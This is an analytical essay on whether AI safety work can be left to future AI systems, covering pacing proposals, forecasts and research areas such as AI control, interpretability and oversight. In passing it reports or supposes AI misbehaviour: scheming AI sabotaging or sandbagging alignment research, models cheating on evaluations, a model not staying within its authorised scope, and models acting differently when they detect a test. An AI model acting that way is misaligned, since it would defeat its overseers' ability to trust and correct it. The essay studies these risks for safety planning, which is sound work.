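The paper also suggests that the best time for a pause is after the advanced system exists but before its release, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one illustrative set of assumptions, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. This cuts the risk by about 48% in the first 1.3 years, and the remaining risk by only 23% in the following five. The paper warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and a late pause only works if a company can safely hold back a system it has already built.

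Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed the direction of his essay, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China responded by calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which could make later cooperation easier but doesn't slow AI development.

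On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and announced steps Anthropic would take by itself. Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

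The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how long these measures would delay the full automation of AI research. The table gives the median estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | about 2 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks |
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2–3 days |

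Postponing pretraining gains so little because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. The figure for the longer wait is generous because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, two months is only a sixth of the shorter period Amodei hoped for.

Anthropic's staffing changes may matter more than the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. A hundred people add about twelve person-years of safety work in six weeks, but 100 person-years if they stay for a year. The 14-day wait also exempts safety research, so safety researchers can use a new model for two weeks before capabilities researchers can. This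 head start may be more useful than a general delay of the same length to someone who has left work for AI to do later.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether there was much of a slowdown. Outsiders never saw the original pretraining schedule and can't check when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors, and it kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could check some of this, if Anthropic lets them see enough and publish what they find.

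Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

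Even Amodei's smaller goal may need China's cooperation. He puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If American companies slowed down by a year or two and Chinese companies didn't, the American lead would be gone before the extra time ran out. Amodei hopes restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China will protect the lead. If they fail and China doesn't slow down too, American safety researchers may get less than a year of extra time.

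## Whether later help comes in time, can be trusted and is used for safety

Anyone who leaves safety work to future AI systems depends on three things. AI has to become able to do the work while there is still time to use the results. People have to be able to get good, honest work out of it. And whoever controls the AI has to spend enough of its labour on safety. Together they make up q, the chance in the rough test that somebody does the postponed work well and in time:

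q = timing × trust × use.

As in the earlier example, three chances of 70% multiply to about 34%. Raising one of them to 90% raises q to only 44%. The lowest of the three chances also limits q. If there is a 30% chance that companies will spend enough AI labour on safety, q can't be higher than 30%, however early and trustworthy the AI is.

As with Ord's kinds of waste, multiplying gives too low an answer if the same cause affects all three chances. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each chance is 90% if it is slow and 50% if it is fast. Each chance is 70% on average, so multiplying the averages gives 34%. But q is 73% in the slow case and 12.5% in the fast one, which averages 43%. The higher average should give little comfort to someone who worries mainly about fast progress, because waiting is a bad bet in that case.

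### Help that arrives with the danger

Owen Cotton-Barratt analyses the timing problem using the concept of a safety tax, the extra investment developers must make to keep a technology safe. The tax can change as the technology becomes more powerful, and it is higher if people want more confidence that nothing will go wrong. The outcome depends on how much developers can invest in capabilities and in safety, and on whether they can agree not to let safety fall behind.

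Unlike most technologies, such as better solar panels, AI might help engineers do research and diplomats negotiate treaties. Each advance in AI may therefore change how much people can do about the problem, as well as the size of the problem.

Suppose a company stays safe as long as it does one unit of safety research for every four units of capabilities research, which takes 20% of its research budget. If AI makes capabilities research five times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, the company has to spend 38% of that budget on safety to keep the same ratio. If safety research becomes five times as productive and capabilities research twice as productive, 9% is enough.

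Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax is fairly low for the first AGI, because a system about as clever as a person would struggle to gain power of its own and could hardly run a leading AI laboratory in secret. He also expects it to be low for very advanced superintelligence, because by then researchers or their AI systems will probably have worked out the general theory and found designs that need little supervision. He expects the tax to peak in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. That is also when AI could automate one field much faster than another, and capabilities research is more likely to get ahead because its results are easier to measure. He isn't very confident in these predictions.

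If he is right, nobody should count on very advanced AI to do the safety work, since the worst danger comes before it exists. Most of the help would have to come from AI of roughly human ability, and people would have to use the results before AI became much cleverer. AI might also help rival companies and governments agree to pay a high safety tax, but only if it can do so before the tax peaks.

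In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. So somebody will probably have a capable AI researcher for at least some time before a loss of control, though we can't tell from his argument how long.

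The time between AI becoming able to take over safety research and becoming vastly superhuman could be very short. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers the possibility that AI can take over this research only once it learns from as few examples as the best human experts do. Such an AI could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, so it might become vastly superhuman in less than a month. Greenblatt tentatively thinks safety research doesn't require such efficient learning, because AI can make up for slower learning with more data and other advantages.

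He also argues against waiting for a more capable AI than the job needs. Such an AI might work 500 times as fast as a person instead of 20 times, but people would still need at least a few months to make sure they could rely on it. Suppose they need three months, and the AI then does research that would take a person two years. The whole process takes 4.2 months at 20 times human speed and a little over three months at 500 times. The more capable AI saves about five weeks but is harder to align.

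Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic's 14-day head start for safety researchers is hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows to 85 when he should stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

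If the law required waits of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants, the same six generations would give safety researchers 12 to 18 months in total. AI progress would be delayed by less than that, since capabilities researchers could keep using older models during each wait. Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and it has said it will postpone pretraining beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A delay that depends on progress is more useful to safety researchers than one with a fixed end, provided the company sets a strict standard for that progress.

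Lifland, who thinks safety research needs many more years, calls the companies' plans for speeding it up with AI "nebulous".

### Whether people can trust the work

Carlsmith's essay is mostly about what could go wrong once AI is capable of alignment research. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Jan Leike, who used to lead OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence. An alignment MVP is AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. He therefore thinks that whether humans could align superintelligence by themselves is the wrong question.

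He looks most closely at the failure where people can't tell whether the AI's research is any good. An AI might write what its reviewers would like to hear, or cheat to get a good score. Reviewers might also read its work and be unable to judge it.

Reviewers judge research partly by its source. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a long, consistent alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent so much detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence. Similarly, a scientist who reads a colleague's paper can usually assume that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. She has less reason to assume this about an AI, so she has to check the paper itself more carefully.

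How hard this is depends on the type of research. Some alignment work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats, and anyone can see whether the number improved. Much of the rest is like biology or physics, where experts argue about what an experiment means and settle many of the arguments with another experiment. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about both kinds of research.

He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which nobody can test or prove by the time they need to judge it. Examples are an overall strategy for building superintelligence safely, or an argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. People evaluate this sort of work by thinking and arguing about it, as philosophers do, and philosophers still disagree about a lot. Human alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't obvious whose standards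 the AI should meet.

Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first, so that people could use large amounts of it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, although he assumes that superintelligence will. If an alignment MVP does require them, humans may have to make those advances, because deferring them to AI would be circular.

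He takes some comfort from the fact that companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem, since they also need to know whether the results are good when they use AI to design products or improve their models. But mistakes in alignment research can do more harm. A company can repeat a training run that an AI's cheating has ruined, but it may not get another chance if the cheating hides a flaw in the argument that a system is safe. Companies might also not solve the problem for a field like biology until after they have built much more powerful systems.

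*Preparing for Automated Alignment* points out that early success could be misleading. AI systems might do well on the first projects people give them, and the people checking their work might relax just as errors become more dangerous. The essay's author proposed giving safety researchers AI output with undisclosed flaws to see whether they noticed. If they missed simple flaws, they would probably miss subtle ones too. The author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, so the worry is plausible but largely untested. In a similar study, several teams examined a model that other researchers had tampered with.

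All of this assumes an AI that isn't scheming. A scheming AI might sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. Reviewers who are good at spotting honest mistakes may not spot intentional ones, and even perfect reviewers can't assess research the AI chose not to produce. The comparison with other fields also becomes less reassuring, since a scheming AI could do excellent biology and poor alignment research.

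Carlsmith sees three ways around this. Scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use, or people might detect or prevent it. Failing that, they might still get safe and useful work out of a scheming AI, but he finds that option "quite scary".

It can be hard to establish even what a recent AI model can do. In June 2026, METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The low figure is about a day and a half of a person's work, and the high one is nearly seven working weeks. Someone hoping to hand over a month-long project couldn't tell from those estimates whether the model could do it.

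A capable AI can also be unsafe to use. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is encouraging that the tests found the problem before the release. But anyone who had planned to use the model in October had to wait, so help that can't be trusted can also come late. The wait was short in this case, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November.

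The remaining failures on Carlsmith's list are more ordinary. Alignment is a young field and has few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from and few experts to correct it. Getting an AI to do any particular job well also takes a lot of tedious effort, which people may not make. Even if they get everything right, they may have too little time, computing power or staff to do enough research. Carlsmith considers these problems extremely serious and admits he has no clever answer.

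People can reduce some of them in advance, for instance by collecting examples of good research. In the rough test, this preparation adds to B and also raises q, so a small amount of early work can make it safer to leave the rest until later.

### Handing over the whole job

Carlsmith's alignment MVP could still work under human supervision. Greenblatt considers a more drastic step, in which AI systems do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other risks and make the strategic decisions. He thinks that as AI becomes more capable, companies will find it harder to compete without doing this.

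His conditions are demanding. The AI systems must not be scheming or trying to seize power, and they must continue to let some legitimate group of people correct them. They also have to do good work where nobody can properly check it, which requires good judgement as well as technical skill. This work includes aligning the next generation, dealing with dangers from other AI projects, finding ways to gain more time, and deciding when to make AI more capable and when to hold off.

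Greenblatt guesses that it would be enough for AI systems to have judgement as good as the best human safety experts, even though those experts disagree about important questions. The systems would also have to stay aligned while doing work that would take people decades. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting them to match the experts safely for even a month, because the systems could then help extend that period.

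The systems don't have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which good enough systems make their successors wiser and more aligned than themselves, and those successors do the same. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but less sure how easy it is to reach.

The chance that a series of handovers goes well depends heavily on whether each generation makes the next handover safer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first handover goes badly wrong, and five more follow. If all six are equally risky, the chance that they all go well is 53%. If each generation halves the risk of the next handover, the chance is 82%, and it stays above 80% however many more generations follow. In the second case, nearly all the danger is in the first few handovers, so people should spend their time on those.

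Greenblatt guesses, with a question mark, that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of only about a month over other dangers, such as rival AI projects. That estimate applies only if the systems get a good start, and his essay mostly sets aside the problem of making sure the first systems aren't scheming. If the chance of a good start were 60%, the overall chance of success by this route would be about 54%.

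Getting that start also takes time. A company with a four-month lead could spend three months making its first systems trustworthy, leaving them one month to work. Greenblatt expects that people won't know at the time how best to divide the lead. AI systems might extend it, for example by helping governments reach agreements, but a company can't be sure of that when it hands the work over to them.

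He writes that handing over in a rush "poses huge risks", and he would much prefer more time for safety work. He still thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option for a company that can't get more time. Someone who defers alignment work today shouldn't treat his 90% as an estimate of q, because it describes the later part of a process whose earlier part is probably harder.

### How companies would divide the labour

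Even if trustworthy AI researchers arrive in time, the companies that own them will decide what they work on. Sceptics expect the companies to assign them much as they assign their human staff. AI companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, but most of their researchers work on capabilities, and the companies say they have to keep up with their competitors. The sceptics see no reason for this to change once a company has human-level AI, since its closest rival will probably be only a few months behind.

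The danger may be much more obvious by then, which would give companies a stronger reason to change course. Still, a company that intends to put safety first later could make that promise more believable by moving some of its effort to safety now.

Another reply is that the share doesn't need to change. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, including 50 on safety, and AI multiplies the output of both groups by 20. The 50 safety researchers now do as much as 1,000 did before, but new models also arrive 20 times as fast, so the safety team does no more work per model. It does more only if safety work speeds up more than capabilities research. If a shortage of computing power limited capabilities research to a fivefold speed-up while safety work still sped up 20-fold, the safety team would do four times as much work per model.

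There is some reason to expect AI help to speed up safety research more than capabilities research. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, and Greenblatt expects safety work to benefit more from abundant AI thinking. But capabilities research has the advantage of being easier to score, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

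Anthropic has published some of the few figures on how a company divides its resources. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it and how computing power is divided. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety between 13 and 20 July, and about 12% on research driven by AI.

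Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, instead reports that between 6% and 12% went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. The two accounts differ on what the 12% refers to, but safety gets no more than 12% in either.

A 6% share means that Anthropic used about one unit of computing power on safety for every 16 it used on other AI research. Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, partly because safety experiments can need little of it. The figure also covers only a week in July, so it is weak evidence about the company after November, when it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

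Nobody knows whether that is enough. Greenblatt thinks the extra work needed to keep successive AI systems safe could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves. It could also be ten times the work of making the systems more capable, in which case safety would need 91% of the total. He expects the burden to fall eventually, but it could be high during the period that matters most.

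Even a small share of AI labour can be a lot of labour. Ghaffary reports that in August more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. If 6% of them worked on safety, that would be more than 1,800 agents. Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that all the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. But agents can't replace people at every task, and the other 94% would be working on something else.

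OpenAI's record shows how uncertain a promise of future resources can be. In July 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power to safety. The following May, it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control. According to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*, Leike, who co-led the team, went to Anthropic and said the team hadn't received the computing power it was promised because OpenAI was focused on launching products.

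Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reports that in August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge as at least 20% for safety efforts "across the entire company". That wording could cover many things besides research on aligning future systems, such as filtering harmful requests to a chatbot. Someone who left a research problem to OpenAI because of the pledge could not have known how much of the 20% would go to that problem.

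The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI said that new safety monitoring had increased its use of computing power by about that much (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a substantial cost, and it shows that the company will spend money on safety when its current models cause trouble. But this spending is for monitoring those models, and it doesn't necessarily advance research on aligning later ones.

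*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of published research has risen at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but has clearly fallen at Anthropic. Companies may not publish all their safety research, so a falling share doesn't prove that a company is doing less of it.

Companies also pay others to do safety research. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total at more than £27 million, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI said it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as AI improved. A company may neglect such research when it assigns work to its own AI systems.

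Companies' more ambitious reply to the sceptics is that they will match the pace of capabilities to the pace of safety. OpenAI says much of its alignment work is meant to keep progress on alignment level with progress on capabilities. The slowdown Amodei called for in September goes further, because it would hold capabilities back so that prevention could keep up. If companies did this, the share of AI labour that went to safety would matter less, because a small team could finish its work before the next model arrived.

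Company policy can change quickly, though, and not always in this direction. In August, when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic saw no need to pause, but by the end of November it had postponed its next model. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it believed nobody could build AI safely, but it would decide for itself when that point had come. Greenblatt worries instead that developers will be biased towards making AI more capable and will use safety as an excuse.

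A law could make such decisions less dependent on one company's judgement. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed legislation that would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. He argues that voluntary promises aren't enough because a single careless company could endanger everyone. In the meantime, Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as how it divides its computing power, which would show whether the share used for safety was rising as AI did more of the research.

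A funder who saves money to buy AI labour later is less affected by these decisions, since she can choose what the AI works on. But she can only buy what companies are willing to sell. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. If the most capable systems stay inside the companies, she will only be able to buy weaker ones, and work on problems that need the best AI will still depend on the companies' priorities.

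## Which technical safety problems can wait

A technical safety problem can wait for AI labour if AI will later be able to do the work well and nobody needs the results before then. Many problems meet only one of these conditions. Monitoring software for today's agents, for example, is needed now, so it can't wait even if AI will soon be very good at building it. Perhaps nobody will need a mathematical theory of trustworthy AI for years, but waiting for AI to produce one gains little if AI is bad at it.

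In the rough test, the value of later work (E2) depends partly on how good AI's work is, and the chance that it comes in time (q) depends partly on when people need the results. That chance is especially low for some problems, because people need the results before they can trust the AI systems that would do the work.

### Three ways to judge research

As Carlsmith argues, AI can more easily take over research that people can judge with a number or an experiment than conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing.

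He thinks experimental science has succeeded because researchers can test ideas against results and check some claims with mathematics. Economists can rarely run controlled experiments, so they have more trouble settling arguments. Einstein's theory of relativity was abstract, but it made predictions that others could test, so by this standard it doesn't count as conceptual research.

Some questions that researchers can only argue about at first can be tested later. When researchers proposed ways of overseeing powerful AI in 2018, they mostly had to argue about whether the methods would work, but they can now try some of them on real models. Waiting for such tests to become possible can therefore help even if AI systems do none of the research, unless people have to act on the answer before then.

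In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) wrote in March that he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical alignment work, such as running a planned experiment, within six to 12 months. He expected AI to help much less with turning a vague worry into a precise question, perhaps doubling the speed of that work, with no big change within 18 months. He therefore advised funders to pay for people who can decide what to study instead of people who mainly carry out experiments.

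Africa's forecast for technical work may prove too fast. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents were still completing fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But some of those tasks weren't well specified, and his forecast runs until March 2027.

### Wehner's ranking of ten research areas

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner (2026) tried to predict which research areas AI would speed up first. He chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and asked in what order, but not when, they would start to progress ten times as fast as today.

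Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers for areas that AI could speed up more easily. He skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on each area before giving his own ratings, then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for theirs. His ratings count for five-eighths of the result and the models' for three-eighths. The table shows the weight he gave each factor and the average ratings for the two groups.

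| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour, not computing power, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

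The next table gives the weighted average for each area. AI control means safeguards that should work even if an AI tries to get around them.

| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training efficiency | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
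| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

Capabilities research has a higher average score than safety research mostly because of the feedback factor. Without that factor, the averages are almost equal, at 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. The scheming factor matters much less. Removing it gives averages of 5.40 and 6.34, and Wehner wrote in the comments that doing so wouldn't change his conclusion.

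Alignment theory's score is low but still too high. More than 70% of it comes from the maximum rating for not depending on computing power, which doesn't help if an AI has no good ideas about the subject. Without that factor, theory scores 1.6 out of 10.

Wehner spent about a week on the study and is unsure of both the ratings and the weights. Changing the weights can change the conclusions. He notes that AI might speed up all ten areas at almost the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter. He also acknowledges leaving out how easily researchers can divide up the work, where people would remain the bottleneck, what partial automation would do, and whether researchers would move between areas.

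A commenter pointed out that Wehner assumes capabilities research needs relatively little creativity. That may be true of improving today's language models, but inventing the transformer, the design they are based on, took a new idea. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if the next big advance came from a different kind of AI.

The low safety scores mean waiting for AI to get better at safety research is likely to bring less help, and that help may arrive after AI has already accelerated capabilities research. The scores therefore don't justify postponing safety research. Wehner advises people to concentrate on ideas, concepts and identifying threats, and to leave engineering-heavy work for AI.

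Any such ranking could be wrong about what AI will automate first. One interpretability researcher suspects that now is the wrong time for his work, because AI could do much of it later. But he doesn't trust his forecasts enough to plan entirely around them. He would shift the mix of research towards work that will be hard to automate, but wouldn't make it extremely different from what people would choose if they ignored automation.

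### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they can't wait for next year's AI to test next month's model. But they can leave that AI much of the work on tests for later models, especially building large numbers of realistic scenarios.

Hobbhahn imagines AI agents that maintain a million such scenarios and improve them continuously. He thinks specialised AI may be able to do this at least one generation before AI can automate AI research in general, because writing tests is a narrower skill. He is less confident that AI can write tests of what a model can do than tests of how it tends to behave, since an AI may struggle to write a test for abilities it lacks. A possible solution is to use tasks that no current AI can complete but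 whose results a computer can check.

Recent evidence suggests that agents still need people to decide what to test. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how people direct agents that create benchmarks, finds that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also finds that current agents aren't good enough at finding where an AI has cheated. This is a serious weakness in a test writer, because a high score means little if the model could have cheated. AI models have also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

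Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A model that knows this might behave unusually well or hide its abilities. Hobbhahn therefore wants researchers to find ways to measure and reduce this awareness before they run the other tests. That work should start now, since the results of those tests depend on it.

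### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into many "features", some of which correspond to recognisable concepts, such as text in Portuguese. Once researchers have chosen a method, much of the work is repetitive. Hobbhahn thinks AI could soon label features, check the labels and try small variations on existing methods. He expects that inventing a completely new approach will be harder to automate than typical capabilities research.

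*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on this kind of work. For each of 20 concepts, an agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features of a small language model. The agent wrote its own test texts, compared the features that responded and chose one. The best agent, which used Kimi K3, scored 65.82 overall, while features that experts chose scored 85.56.

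The agents came close to the experts at finding features that responded to the right texts and not to similar ones, with a top score of 92.91 against 98.92. They did much worse when the researchers strengthened a chosen feature to see whether the model would write more about the concept, with the best agent scoring 31.47 and the experts 57.75. The agents also often misread their own measurements, so people would still have to check their conclusions.

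It can be hard to tell how good such agents are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published human explanations for six tasks. The agent seemed competitive, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had apparently memorised at least one of the published answers and could guess others from superficial clues.

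Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Researchers had described one component of a model as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples, the component gave the previous word the most attention in only 42% of them.

AI may be able to help with the checking too. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that examine the code and data behind interpretability research as well as the write-up. The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers missed.

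In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI find and explain features while people set the goals, check a random sample of perhaps 5% of the explanations and draw the conclusions. They expect automated interpretability to be useful soon but rate it as poor at withstanding deception by a model. They rate research aimed at a complete understanding of how a model works highly on this measure, but expect it to take a long time. Someone who worries mainly about scheming therefore has more reason to start on the slower research now.

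The researcher who doubts the timing of his own work thinks people may not need interpretability to safely use the first AI systems that do research. Less speculative safeguards might be enough, and he would rather see more work on those now. But he thinks it is hard to develop good concepts without experiments. If experiments today help people define what counts as a good explanation of a model, AI can later search for explanations that meet the definition. The experiments that serve this purpose may be quite different from those he would run for their own sake.

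A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay fears that automating interpretability too well could set off recursive self-improvement before anyone has a theory that would still hold for superintelligence. On that view, leaving the experiments to AI is safe only if people first make enough progress on the theory.

### Overseeing systems that outperform their overseers

People need scalable oversight to rely on research they can't fully check. If they left all the work on scalable oversight to AI systems, they would have to trust those systems' research before they had a good way to check it.

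Hobbhahn thinks progress on oversight depends mostly on new concepts, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes one that is missing. Existing methods like debate break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges a smaller question that decides the dispute. But these methods don't show how to combine the answers when the evidence is correlated.

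Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 10%. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if she had estimated each one's reliability correctly.

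Researchers can begin to study such problems without superhuman AI. One proposal is to use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Researchers give the non-experts an oversight method, then check their verdicts against the experts' to see whether the method helps. These experiments should start now, because the results will help companies decide how far to rely on research done by AI.

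Trying many variations of a method can wait for better agents, but people still have to judge whether a method that succeeds in an experiment will work outside it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that Wen and colleagues' agents searched for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and recovered 97% of the performance otherwise lost to weak teaching. Two human researchers recovered 23%. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.

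Experts disagree about how much of the conceptual work has to come first. Carlsmith points out that people at first only need to oversee AI that is as good as top human researchers, which should be much easier than overseeing a superintelligence. The experimental work he wants to automate first could include tests of oversight methods nobody has thought of yet. Africa is less hopeful about fast progress. He reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate has moved slowly, even with a strong team and access to automation, partly because the AI juries tended to make the same mistakes.

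Methods for overseeing superintelligence can probably wait if Carlsmith is right. Methods for checking the first AI researchers can't.

### Alignment theory

Alignment theorists try to define precisely what it means for an AI to be aligned or deceptive, and to prove things about such systems. They can leave many of the proofs to later AI systems, but they probably shouldn't leave the definitions to them.

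In March, Africa guessed that AI would take six to 12 months longer to master well-defined mathematical work than experimental work on AI. At the time, the best model had solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't directly comparable, but progress this fast suggests that a theorist with a precise conjecture should think hard before spending a year proving it.

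FrontierMath doesn't test whether an AI can choose the right thing to prove. A researcher defining deceptive alignment, for example, needs a definition precise enough to test, and has to be confident that the test would catch the behaviour people are worried about. An AI can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa thinks people will have to judge them for the foreseeable future. He knew of no good benchmark for this skill, so there is little evidence for his view. According to him, people in three of the five research programmes he considered said they hadn't yet found the right precise questions.

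People also disagree about when anyone will need the theory. Carlsmith observes that some think conceptual research is almost the only alignment work that matters, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. He thinks people can probably build AI systems that are good at alignment research without major conceptual advances. If so, most of the theory could wait for those systems. But waiting could be disastrous if, as Soares argues, parts of the theory take decades of work that has to be done in sequence.

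A few people can work on definitions with little computing power, so starting now takes few resources compared with what it could save if Soares is right. Their work would also give AI better-defined problems to solve later.

### Protecting model weights from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the company's permission. Barez and colleagues note that once a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove the filters that block dangerous requests. A thief could do the same, and improving security later wouldn't recover the stolen copy. A company therefore needs to protect a dangerous model from the moment it exists.

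Hobbhahn refers readers to Buck Shlegeris's essay *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. If Shlegeris is right, companies can leave much of their code review, searching for weaknesses and watching for intruders until AI can do more of it. But AI also helps attackers, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a company that waits for better AI defenses may be attacked by AI before it has them.

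Other protections take a long time however good the AI is. Hobbhahn expects single improvements to hardware or physical security to take months or years. He says the same about changing an organisation's culture, for instance from a start-up's to something closer to a military's. Staff need time to get used to following new security rules, even if an AI can write them quickly.

Companies can also make a model less dangerous if stolen by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. Barez and colleagues describe small models whose developers had filtered out material on biological threats. The models remained resistant even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material. A model like this could still look up dangerous information online, so filtering doesn't replace security. Developers also have to filter the data before pretraining, so they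 can't wait until they learn that someone is trying to steal the model.

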